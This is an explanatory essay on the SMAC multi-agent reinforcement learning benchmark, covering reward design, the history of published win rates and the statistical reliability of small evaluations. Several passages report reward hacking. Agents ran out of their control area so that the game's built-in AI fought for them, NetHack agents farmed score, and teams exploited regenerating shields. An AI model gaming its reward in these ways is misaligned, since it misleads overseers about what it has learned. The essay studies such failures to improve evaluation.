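Shields widen the gap between the game's damage total and SMAC's reward. Suppose a team strips a Zealot's 50-point shield, waits for it to recharge and strips it again. The game's total for damage dealt should be 100. SMAC's default reward yields 150 raw points if no other damage occurs while the shield recharges, and the version that subtracts the recharge yields 50. If a paper reports "damage dealt" without naming its source, the figure could be any of these three.

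To save time, SMAC does not restart the game after each battle. According to the repository's documentation, it kills the remaining units with a debugging command, and the map then creates both armies again. The game's running totals therefore include earlier battles, so a researcher who uses them to score one battle needs to subtract their values at the start of that battle and check whether the forced deaths affect them.

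### When damage and victory come apart

A team can deal a lot of damage and still play poorly, even in battles without shields. In the earlier three-a-side example, the blue Marines had dealt more damage than their opponents after three volleys but still lost.

A team can also win while doing little damage itself. SMACv2 generates armies at random but keeps Banelings rare because, according to its repository, too many of them lead the algorithm to learn a simpler strategy of hiding in a corner and relying on all the enemies to explode. A team can win this way, but its damage figures would be of little use in working out how it won.

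Low damage taken is just as ambiguous. Kiting is supposed to reduce it, and Samvelyan and colleagues estimate that the Stalkers in 3s_vs_5z must kite for at least 100 steps. Stalkers that keep running without stopping to shoot may take no damage, but they lose when time runs out. If they landed a few shots first, their ratio of damage dealt to damage taken could still be very high.

Sacrificing units raises damage taken but can win the battle. In the decoy plan on corridor, each Zealot that dies as bait adds at least 150 points to the damage taken. The default reward does not count this damage. With the optional penalty at p = 0.5, each Zealot death subtracts 80 raw points from the team's reward, while killing a Zergling adds 45. The decoy must then lead to about two extra kills per dead Zealot to offset the penalty, unless it also turns a defeat into a victory.

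Damage figures are therefore most useful for comparing battles with the same result. When a team loses, more damage to the enemy often means it came closer to winning, if shields were not recharging. When it wins, less damage taken usually means a safer victory.

### Sparse or shaped rewards

The sparse reward has the advantage of matching the benchmark's goal, because damage dealt cannot make up for a defeat. If every battle ends with the destruction of one army, the mean return is 2w − 1, where w is the win rate.

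The sparse reward gives agents almost nothing to learn from if random play never wins. On corridor, a new team that loses receives −1 whether it kills 20 Zerglings or none, so it has no evidence that killing 20 was better. The shaped reward is higher for the attempt with 20 kills, which can guide the team towards its first win.

The bonus for winning can still be a weak signal. In 3s_vs_5z, the bonus is 4, but a discount factor of 0.99 reduces its value to about 1.5 at the start of a 100-step battle. An agent can earn points for damaging enemy shields much sooner.

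Shaping also changes what the agents are trained to maximise. On 2c_vs_64zg, a team that always kills 63 Zerglings and then loses has a mean return of 18.4, while a team that wins 90% of its battles but achieves nothing in the rest has a mean return of 18. Training on the shaped reward favours the first team, even though it never wins. Few real teams would achieve nothing in a tenth of their battles, but the example shows that shaped return and win rate can rank policies differently even without regeneration.

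Dharna and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *NetHack*, a dungeon game whose final goal is so hard to reach that agents can't learn from it. Researchers instead trained agents on the game's score, and many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters.

SMAC uses the shaped reward for training and the win rate for evaluation. A team that repeatedly damages regenerating enemy shields instead of winning may earn a high return in training, but it will have a low win rate in testing. The default reward is therefore defensible despite its flaws, as long as papers do not present the return as a substitute for wins.

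Agents could exploit the win/loss signal too, at least in early versions. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without shaping, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, at which point StarCraft II's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The team saw rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. The designers changed the boundary rules to stop agents from escaping the area in this way.

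## 2019 to 2022: the test procedure and the rise to near-perfect win rates

The best algorithm in the SMAC paper had an average win rate of about 65% across the 14 scenarios. Two years later, another group reached 96%. Most of the improvement came from training known algorithms better. Papers still report very different scores for the same algorithm on the same scenario.

### The 2019 test procedure

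Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and ran 32 test battles without exploration, so each agent always took the action it rated highest. They ran each experiment five times independently. Their plots show the median win rate of the five runs during training, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

They recommended the median because one unusual run can distort a mean. But a median can hide failed runs. If the five runs win 31, 30, 29, 12 and 0 of their 32 battles, the median is 91% and the mean is 64%.

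The results table gives the highest median from any test in the last 250,000 steps, so each score is the best of about 25. This favours tests that went well by chance, and 32 battles give only a rough estimate. The scores were probably also smoothed. A win rate over 32 battles moves in steps of about 3 points, so the median of five runs could be 0% or 3%, but not the 1% listed for QMIX on corridor.

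### The first results

The table gives win rates in percent.

| Group | Scenario | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Easy | 2s3z | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| Easy | 3s5z | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| Easy | 1c3s5z | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| Easy | 10m_vs_11m | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| Hard | 2c_vs_64zg | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
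| Hard | bane_vs_bane | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| Hard | 5m_vs_6m | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Hard | 3s_vs_5z | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| Super hard | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Super hard | 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Super hard | 27m_vs_30m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Super hard | MMM2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Super hard | corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The heuristic has the whole team attack the nearest enemy until that enemy dies, then attack the next nearest. It ignores the limits on what each agent can see. Its scores are more precise than those of the learning algorithms because each one is based on 1,000 battles.

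This simple heuristic averages a 19% win rate over the 14 scenarios, slightly more than COMA's 18%. It also beats IQL on 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z. These algorithms had therefore not learned even basic focus fire well enough to match the heuristic. On 2s_vs_1sc, however, the heuristic never wins, while all four algorithms win at least 98% of their battles.

Samvelyan and colleagues based the three difficulty groups on how well the algorithms performed. The easy scenarios mainly check that a new implementation works, since QMIX exceeds a 95% win rate on all five. Each hard scenario poses its own difficulty, such as the 64 possible targets in 2c_vs_64zg. On the super-hard scenarios, only QMIX made real progress, and only on two of the five.

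The labels therefore describe the algorithms of 2019 as much as the battles. The heuristic wins 43% of battles on the "hard" bane_vs_bane and none on the "easy" 2s_vs_1sc. Researchers still use the labels. In *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition*, for example, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) emphasise their method's gains on hard and super-hard scenarios.

Samvelyan and colleagues drew two testable conclusions from these results. They suspected that exploration was the main obstacle on many super-hard scenarios. They also thought the results showed the advantage of value-based methods such as QMIX, which can reuse old battles many times, over policy-gradient methods such as COMA, which learn from fresh ones.

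### Independent PPO

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) soon cast doubt on the second conclusion. It tested IPPO, a policy-gradient method in which each critic receives only one agent's observations.

After 10 million training steps, IPPO had median win rates of 80% on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. In 2019, QMIX's win rates on the same scenarios were 1%, 3% and 2%. On all three, IPPO also did better than the QMIX runs that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues plotted beside it.

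They attributed much of this to PPO's clipping. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. For each action, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

They set ε to 0.2, so if an action turned out well, the agent gains nothing further from raising its probability by more than 20% in one update. The limit matters in a team because what an agent has learned can become useless if its teammates' behaviour changes suddenly.

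To test the explanation, they removed the clipping of both the policy and the critic, and performance was poor on all six scenarios they tried. Clipping also slows learning, so they checked whether a lower learning rate would have the same effect and found that it did not.

A critic that received the central state did substantially worse than the local critics on a selection of hard scenarios, even though the central state contains information that no single agent has. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concluded that the value of the central state in SMAC was unclear.

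### MAPPO and what the critic receives

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. SMAC's central state leaves out facts about the agent whose return the critic must estimate, including its ID, available actions and distance to other units. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the critic both the central state and the agent's own observation. In a second version, they removed the duplicate features.

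The central state alone gave weaker results on the harder scenarios. Joining all the agents' observations also worked badly, especially with large teams, because the input became very long. The two combined inputs did well, and the one without duplicates did better on a few scenarios.

With that version, MAPPO's win rate was at least 84% on each of the 14 scenarios, including 100% on corridor, 88% on 6h_vs_8z and 91% on MMM2. IPPO, which Yu and colleagues also trained, nearly matched it on almost every scenario. The main exception was 27m_vs_30m, where IPPO's win rate was 70% and MAPPO's was 94%. Central information may therefore help with very large teams, but most SMAC scenarios don't require it.

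Other choices mattered as much as the critic's input:

- **Reusing data:** PPO can train on each batch of battles several times. Five or ten passes worked well, but 15 gave particularly poor results on MMM2 and corridor. Splitting each batch into four parts, a common practice with single agents, made MAPPO fail on every scenario in that comparison.
- **Dead agents:** A unit's observation becomes zeros when it dies, but the rest of the critic's input does not. Replacing the whole input with zeros and the agent's ID improved results.
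- **Shared networks:** When each agent had its own network, MAPPO's win rate fell from 88% to 11% on 6h_vs_8z and from 91% to 13% on MMM2.

Yu and colleagues describe their tuning as minimal, but they varied the number of passes, the clipping limit and even the type of network between scenarios. On corridor and 6h_vs_8z, for example, the agents had no recurrent memory. Yu and colleagues gave QMIX an equally large search for good settings, so the comparison between the algorithms is fairly even. However, SMAC has no separate scenarios for testing, so such scores measure how well an algorithm can do after someone has tuned it to the scenario being scored.

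### Longer training

Yu and colleagues trained each algorithm until it stopped improving or reached 10 million steps. They also reported scores from earlier in training, to match the training length of RODE, a method in which agents learn to take on roles. The table compares median win rates at the two points. The MAPPO figures are for the version with duplicates removed from the critic's input.

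| Scenario | MAPPO, shorter | MAPPO, longer | IPPO, shorter | IPPO, longer | QMIX, shorter | QMIX, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 66 | 89 | 64 | 88 | 55 | 76 |
| MMM2 | 52 | 91 | 27 | 87 | 83 | 88 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 78 | 88 | 78 | 84 | 3 | 9 |
| corridor | 94 | 100 | 89 | 98 | 64 | 84 |

Training length can change which algorithm looks best. On MMM2, QMIX is 31 points ahead of MAPPO at the earlier point in training but 3 points behind at the end.

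The comparison with RODE has the same problem. Yu and colleagues copied RODE's scores from the RODE paper. At equal training length, MAPPO was comparable or better on 10 of the 14 scenarios, but on MMM2 RODE's win rate was 90% and MAPPO's was 52%. With more training, MAPPO matched or passed RODE on almost every scenario, but RODE was not given the extra training.

Some runs still failed. On the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO's median win rate across six runs was 84%, but the standard deviation was 34 points, so at least one run must have been far worse.

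### QMIX with better settings

Many researchers had tried to improve QMIX by relaxing its rule that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that differences in the code explained many of the reported gains. They kept the rule and changed how QMIX was trained.

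One change was to the optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to adjust the network. QMIX normally used RMSProp, and switching to Adam raised its win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points when several copies of the game ran in parallel.

Hu and colleagues also changed the target that QMIX learns to predict. The usual target is one real reward plus an estimate of everything that follows. Early in training that estimate is poor, so they averaged over targets that use more real rewards:

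Gᵏ = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …), where k stands for the chosen value of λ.

Gₙ uses n real rewards followed by the estimate. With λ = 0.6, the usual one-step target has a weight of 40%, the two-step target 24%, and so on. Setting λ to 0.6 sped up learning, but 0.9 made it worse because long sums of real rewards vary a lot from battle to battle.

Exploration mattered most on 6h_vs_8z. Spreading the decline in random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised QMIX's win rate by 38 points, but training collapsed when the decline was spread over one million. This supports Samvelyan and colleagues' suspicion that exploration was an obstacle. The result on corridor fits less well, since changing the optimiser made such a large difference there.

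Hu and colleagues ran eight copies of the game in parallel, which let them collect 10 million steps within nine hours on an ordinary gaming graphics card. This made long training practical, but for a fixed number of battles, running fewer copies gave better results because the networks received more updates.

QMIX, tuned separately for each of 15 scenarios, reached a best median win rate of 100% on 12 of them and at least 90% on the other three. These scores made SMAC look almost solved, but Ellis and colleagues later found that some teams could win even when each agent observed only the time step and its own identity.

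Hu and colleagues also searched for general settings using just two scenarios, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They applied these settings to the other scenarios, with a longer exploration period for 6h_vs_8z. QMIX still reached a 100% win rate on corridor, MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m, which they had not used in the search, so tuning to each scenario was not the only reason for the high scores.

They then applied the same training changes to other algorithms. On nine hard and super-hard scenarios, QMIX's win rate averaged 94%, and four other value-based methods averaged between 90% and 93%. One of the four was VDN, the older method that adds up the agents' values. VDN had won no battles on corridor or 6h_vs_8z in 2019, but it now won 98% and 87% of them, respectively. Better training had therefore made a far larger difference than the choice between VDN and QMIX.

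Equal treatment is hard to define, however. To make network sizes similar, Hu and colleagues shrank the critic of LICA, a policy-gradient method, from about 30 million parameters to 389,000. They also trained LICA on 10 million samples, whereas its designers had used 64 million. Under these conditions, LICA won less than 10% of its games on six of the nine scenarios, which may be a poor guide to how it performs with a larger critic and more training.

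### The version of StarCraft II

Hu and colleagues used version 4.10 of the game and, like WhiRL, warned against comparing their scores directly with earlier ones from version 4.6. They did not measure how much the version change affected scores.

Part of QMIX's rise may therefore come from the change in game version. In later experiments without the new tricks, but with larger training batches and games run in parallel, QMIX won 98% on MMM2 and 100% on 2c_vs_64zg, up from 69% and 58% in 2019. The version, the batches and the amount of training could all have contributed, and the scores alone don't show how much each did.

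The game update can't explain the whole rise, though. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used the older version, 4.6, and better training was still enough for IPPO to win 80% of battles on corridor and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

### Baselines that still disagree

Papers often report different scores for the same baseline, an existing algorithm that researchers run beside their own for comparison, so the score depends on more than the algorithm and the scenario. Hu and colleagues noted that QPLEX, one of the methods that relax QMIX's rule, beat QMIX in the paper that introduced it and lost to QMIX in another. On the corridor scenario, Yu and colleagues list QPLEX at 0% with the shorter training, while Hu and colleagues report 96%.

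The disagreement continued in 2026. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed an extra reward for actions that change what teammates can do later, and compared it with QMIX and MAPPO. In its tests, QMIX won 48% of games on corridor. The next table shows this result beside earlier ones for QMIX.

| Scenario | Samvelyan and colleagues, 2019 | Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021 | Hu and colleagues, plain | Hu and colleagues, general settings | Hu and colleagues, tuned per scenario | *MAGIC*, 2026 |
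|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 90 | 79 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 88 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 83 | 3 | 75 | 93 | not tested |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 39 | 56 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 9 | 0 | 84 | 93 | 59 |
| corridor | 1 | 84 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 48 |

*MAGIC* used the same game version as Hu and colleagues, 4.10, so the version doesn't explain the gap between their results on corridor. Both also trained for 10 million steps, and *MAGIC* used PyMARL2, the code library that Hu and colleagues had released.

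The gap between QMIX's 48% in *MAGIC* and the 100% reported by Hu and colleagues most likely comes from the training settings. *MAGIC* used official or recommended settings where they were available and did not tune them for each map. The papers also summarise their results differently. *MAGIC* averages the last ten tests of each run and takes the mean of five runs, while Hu and colleagues report medians. That can shift a score, but a few failed runs can't explain a gap this large, because the standard deviation across *MAGIC*'s five QMIX runs was only 5 points.

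The difference between MAPPO's scores on corridor is harder to explain. It won 55% of games in *MAGIC* and 100% in the 2021 experiments of Yu, Velu and colleagues. Both groups used the same learning rate, 3,200 steps of play per update, five passes over the data and a clipping limit of 0.2. The *MAGIC* agents had recurrent memory, while the 2021 agents had none on this map, and the critic's input may also have differed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had earlier quoted a MAPPO score of 0% on corridor from the anonymous 2020 paper that proposed the method.

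Later papers do not have uniformly weaker baselines. QMIX's win rate on 6h_vs_8z was 59% in *MAGIC* but only 9% in the 2021 tests by Yu, Velu and colleagues, who had tuned it with a grid search. They raised it to 40% by adding the agents' observations to the input of QMIX's mixing network.

*MAGIC* adds an extra reward to MAPPO and raises the win rate on corridor from 55% to 83%. The versions with and without it used the same environment, training budget and policy network, so this is good evidence that the reward helps in that set-up. It doesn't show that the new method is better than the best MAPPO or QMIX, which had both reached 100% on corridor five years earlier. The extra reward might still help a well-tuned MAPPO on other maps, but it couldn't raise a win rate that was already 100% on corridor.

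Comparisons across papers are least reliable on the scenarios where researchers most want to use them. On 3s5z, an easy scenario, QMIX scores between 88% and 100% in all of these papers. On corridor, its scores range from 0% to 100%, so a new algorithm that wins 80% could look much better or worse than QMIX, depending on which paper supplies the baseline. To show progress convincingly on such a scenario, a paper needs to match the baseline's best published score under the same game version and training length, or explain why its baseline falls short.

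## What a win rate from a few battles can show

Published scores differ partly because of training settings, game versions and training length, and partly because of chance. A test win rate comes from a sample of battles, usually 32, and another sample with the same policy would probably give a different figure.

### The error in one test

Suppose a policy has a fixed probability p of winning a battle, and the result of one battle does not affect the next. The number of wins in n battles then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The observed win rate varies around p with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of

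√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a policy's true win rate is 50%, the standard error over 32 battles is 8.8 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give a win rate within 1.96 standard errors, or 17 points, of the true rate, so the same policy could score 34% in one test and 66% in the next. Halving the standard error takes four times as many battles.

A researcher doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the wins. A common shortcut is to put the observed win rate into the formula in place of p, but this fails near 0% and 100%, where many SMAC scores now lie. After 32 wins in 32 battles, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the policy could never lose. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the same shortcut, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), in small tests of language models. It found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed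 results, also perform poorly in such tests, while methods suited to the data are much more reliable.

One such method is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower limit is the true win rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For 32 wins out of 32, the lower limit p satisfies p³² = 0.025, which gives 89%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a policy that loses about one battle in nine. Researchers later tested scripts written by language models on 10 battles, where even 10 wins give a lower limit of only 69%.

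The Wilson interval is a good approximation that needs no special software. For w wins it is

(w + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(w(n − w)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

Its lower limits for the two perfect scores are 89% and 72%. The table below uses exact intervals. In the fourth column, the policy won 9 of 10, 29 of 32, 90 of 100 or 900 of 1,000 battles.

| Battles | 95% margin at a true rate of 50% | 95% interval after winning half | 95% interval after winning about 90% | Lower limit after winning all |
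|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 19–81% | 55–99.7% | 69% |
| 32 | ±17 points | 32–68% | 75–98% | 89% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 40–60% | 82–95% | 96% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 47–53% | 88–92% | 99.6% |

These intervals assume that the battles are independent. If an evaluator reset the game to the same random seed before each one, all 32 results could be copies of a single battle.

### Telling two policies apart

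Comparing two policies takes more battles than measuring one, because both scores contain errors. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that a test at the 5% significance level would detect a real difference four times out of five. The number of battles needed for each policy is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a policy that wins 90% of its battles from one that wins 95% takes about 430 battles per policy. With 32 battles per policy, the weaker one scores higher about 15% of the time and ties about 15% of the time. If one policy wins half its battles, the other must win about 81% for 32 battles per policy to reliably distinguish them.

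Samvelyan and colleagues used a much lower threshold in one of their plots, which counts the scenarios in which an algorithm's median win rate is the highest by at least 1/32, or one battle. If every training run of two algorithms produced a policy that wins 80% of its battles, their medians over five runs would still differ by at least one battle in 77% of comparisons. The plotted counts are smoothed, which should remove some of these accidental leads, but the threshold does little to prevent them.

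Many of QMIX's leads in 2019 were far too large to be explained by which battles were played. On MMM2, for example, it won 69% of battles and VDN won 1%. On 2s3z its lead was only 99% to 97%, a difference of less than one battle in 32.

### The best of many tests

Each score in the 2019 results table is the highest of about 25 medians. Taking the highest value raises the score even if the policy has stopped improving.

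A policy with a fixed win rate of 80% has only a 3% chance of winning 30 or more battles in a test of 32. Over 25 such tests, the chance that it does so at least once is 55%. Its best score in the 25 tests is about 93% on average, 13 points above its true win rate. A policy with a true win rate of 90% has a 58% chance of winning all 32 battles in at least one of the 25 tests.

The 2019 procedure is less biased than this, because it takes the median of five runs before it picks the highest value. If all five runs have a true win rate of 80%, the expected table entry is about 87%. Smoothing would lower it further. Testing an algorithm more often also increases the bias, because each test is another chance at a lucky score.

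This practice has misled researchers outside SMAC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined CURL, a method for learning Atari games from little experience. CURL's developers had reported the best of 10 evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, an older method that CURL was supposed to beat, DER scored far above CURL's published result. Their own experiments strongly supported DER as the better method.

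The choice of score has a smaller effect in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), which tests a method called ICRL on SMAX, a fast imitation of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II. The paper estimates that ICRL has a 94% chance of beating MAPPO in a randomly selected scenario if each run is scored by its highest win rate during training, and an 86% chance if it is scored by its final win rate. Using the highest win rate makes ICRL's advantage look larger, but ICRL is still ahead on final win rate, where the whole 95% interval (73% to 95%) is above 50%.

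Choosing the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, is reasonable for anyone who plans to use the policy. Reporting the score that led to the choice introduces bias. Testing the chosen checkpoint in a new set of battles and reporting that score instead removes the bias.

### More battles do not replace more training runs

Everything so far concerns the win rate of a given policy. A claim about an algorithm also has to allow for differences between training runs. Let μ be the average true win rate over all possible runs and τ the standard deviation of the true rates. If a researcher trains R runs and tests each in n battles, the standard error of the average score is

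√(τ²/R + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/(Rn)).

The first term comes from the choice of runs, and more battles don't reduce it. The table shows the error when the average win rate is 80% and the standard deviation between runs is 10 percentage points.

| Training runs | Battles per run | Total battles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 32 | 320 | 3.8 points |
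| 20 | 32 | 640 | 2.7 points |

Ten runs with 32 battles each give a more precise average than five runs with 1,000 each. The real spread between runs can also be much larger than 10 points. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the 2021 MAPPO experiments by Yu, Velu and colleagues had a standard deviation of 34 points.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how a few runs can mislead. It describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for their random seeds and split into two groups of five. The two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016) on a t-test, the standard check for a difference between two averages.

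The number of runs needed for a comparison depends on the spread between their scores, σ, and on the difference Δ that the researcher wants to detect:

runs per algorithm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ².

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to a measured spread of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. With a spread of 10 points, which is plausible for the harder SMAC scenarios, detecting a 5-point gain would take 63 runs per method. At that spread, five runs per method could reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more.

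Even these numbers are approximate. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that the real error rates of such tests can differ from the calculated ones when the data break the tests' assumptions. SMAC scores often break them, because scores can't exceed 100% and a few runs may fail completely.

### What the median of five hides

The median keeps one unusual run from distorting the score, but such a run may be evidence that the algorithm is unreliable.

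Suppose training fails completely in 30% of runs and produces a policy with a 95% win rate in the rest. The average win rate is then about 67%. But a paper that reports the median of five runs would give a figure near 95% about 84% of the time, because the median drops only if at least three of the five runs fail.

The shaded band from the 25th to the 75th percentile may not show a failed run. With five runs, the 25th percentile is normally the second-lowest score, so one failed run affects neither the median nor the band. In this example, the chance that exactly one run fails is 36%.

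Five runs also leave the median uncertain. Each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so all five fall on the same side about 6% of the time. The range from the worst run to the best therefore contains the true median only about 94% of the time. Publishing all five scores would take little space and show both the failures and the uncertainty.

### Intervals and averages from single-agent research

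To measure how misleading a few runs can be, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of several algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. They then drew smaller sets of runs at random and treated each set as a separate experiment. Papers on this benchmark typically used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating that median precisely would take 50 to 100 runs, far more than would be practical for most projects.

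They therefore looked for ways to learn more from the usual number of runs. They mainly suggested combining scores from all tasks and reporting an interval. A stratified bootstrap draws runs at random, with replacement, separately within each task, calculates the overall score and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. The intervals worked well with 10 runs per task but were too narrow with three.

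The method is much weaker for a single task. On individual Atari games, the interval often missed the true average more than 5% of the time, even with 30 runs. Most SMAC papers make claims about individual scenarios, such as a gain on corridor, so combining tasks does not solve their main problem. If all five runs on a scenario score 100%, every resample also scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

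Agarwal and colleagues recommended replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. It varies less between experiments than the median and is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean. On SMAC, however, it can exclude the scenarios that matter most. An algorithm with five runs on each of 14 scenarios has 70 scores. If it wins every battle on 11 scenarios and none on the other three, all 15 zeros fall in the discarded lowest quarter, so its interquartile mean is 100%, although its mean is 79%.

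Performance profiles, another of their recommendations, avoid this problem. A profile shows the share of runs that score above each threshold. In the example, 79% of runs exceed any threshold below 100%, so the failures remain visible. Agarwal and colleagues also suggested reporting the probability of improvement, used for ICRL above. This measure ignores the size of a gain, so an algorithm that is always slightly better gets the same 100% as one that is always far better.

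Some researchers advise against significance tests because readers tend to take a non-significant result as proof that two methods are equal. A confidence interval for the difference in win rate is more informative. If it runs from −5 to +25 percentage points, the experiment has neither established a gain nor ruled out a large one.

### A protocol for cooperative agents

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) published between 2016 and 2022, 37 of which used SMAC. Twenty-six of the 75 gave no measure of spread, 49 did not state the number of test episodes, and only one used a statistical test. Researchers typically trained 10 to 20 runs in StarCraft experiments before SMAC appeared and about five afterwards, possibly because SMAC took more computation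 to run.

QMIX's scores differed widely between papers. On MMM2, the game version and training length explained some of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on every detail they reported.

Gorsane and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the 2019 SMAC experiments. Across all 14 scenarios, QMIX was clearly better than VDN. They then selected six scenarios: corridor and 6h_vs_8z, where both algorithms had lost almost every battle, plus bane_vs_bane, 5m_vs_6m, 2s_vs_1sc and 3s_vs_5z. On these six, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. In the published table, QMIX averages 65% and VDN 53% over the full set, but VDN leads by 59% to 58% on the six. This error comes from the choice of scenarios, so more battles or runs would not correct it.

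Under their protocol, researchers do 10 training runs and test the policy in 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. They then take the best policy from training and test it in 320 new episodes, which removes the bias from choosing a policy that was lucky in an earlier test. For a policy that wins 80% of its battles, the 95% margin of error also falls from 14 percentage points with 32 episodes to 4 with 320. Even so, 320 battles per policy are too few to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between win rates of 90% and 95%.

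Two details of the protocol suit SMAC poorly. Its interval for a single task, as described, covers only variation between episodes, not between training runs. The protocol also rescales returns on each task so that the worst score in the comparison becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. If all algorithms do almost equally well on an easy scenario, this turns a trivial gap into the largest possible one. Rescaling is also unnecessary for win rates, which already share a scale from 0% to 100%.

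The protocol had no immediate effect. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) extended the survey to 29 papers from April to December 2022, most of them probably planned before the protocol appeared. Reporting of spread had hardly changed, and QMIX's scores still varied widely between papers except on easy scenarios such as 8m.

### Can the learning curve make up for small tests?

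Supporters of small tests can reply that nobody relies on a single test of 32 battles. A run of two million steps with a test every 10,000 steps includes 200 tests, or 6,400 battles, and the whole win-rate curve is more informative than any single point. Gorsane and colleagues kept 32 episodes as the default partly because SMAC is among the most computationally demanding multi-agent benchmarks and they wanted smaller research groups to be able to use it.

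Averaging many tests gives a more precise estimate of the win rate when a policy has stopped improving. The last 25 tests of a run contain 800 battles. If the true win rate stays at 80%, their average has a standard error of only 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 for one test. A researcher who picks the highest test instead of averaging loses this precision. If the win rate is still rising from 70% to 90% during those tests, the average of 80% describes neither the starting policy nor the final one.

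Pooling does little to reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. In the earlier example, where five runs had a spread of 10 points, using 800 battles per run instead of 32 reduces the standard error only from 5.4 to 4.5 points. Tests along a curve all come from the same run, so they cannot show how another run would have turned out.

Saving computing time is a good reason to keep tests small during training, but not to keep the final test small. On 5m_vs_6m, where a battle lasts at most 70 steps, 1,000 final battles add at most 70,000 steps to a training run of two million, or 3.5%. The 6,400 test battles during training take more than six times as much computing time. Testing half as often during training would save 3,200 battles, more than enough for a final test of 1,000.

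Extra training runs take much more time than extra test battles. At the 2019 pace of 8 to 16 hours per run, five more runs on all 14 scenarios would take another 560 to 1,120 hours per algorithm. A group without that much computing time can still run a large final test and publish every run's score. It would then know how good its own policies are, but might still be unsure how good the algorithm usually is.

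### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers usually report some measure of spread, but five runs remain common and the statistics vary. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces the MACA algorithm, uses five runs and evaluations of 40 battles on five SMAC scenarios and six from SMACv2. On each task, it compares the algorithm with the highest average to the other six using t-tests at the 5% level, for a total of 66 tests. If all the algorithms were equally good, about three tests would show a significant difference by chance, and always choosing the highest scorer for the comparison would increase that number.

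The standard deviations in that paper are also surprisingly small. MAPPO scores 75.2% on 5m_vs_6m, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but with 40 battles per run, chance alone should produce a spread of about 7 points between runs. Five tests of 40 battles also can't average 75.2%, because each win adds half a point. The figures therefore probably combine several tests from each run. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but readers need to know how many tests went into each score.

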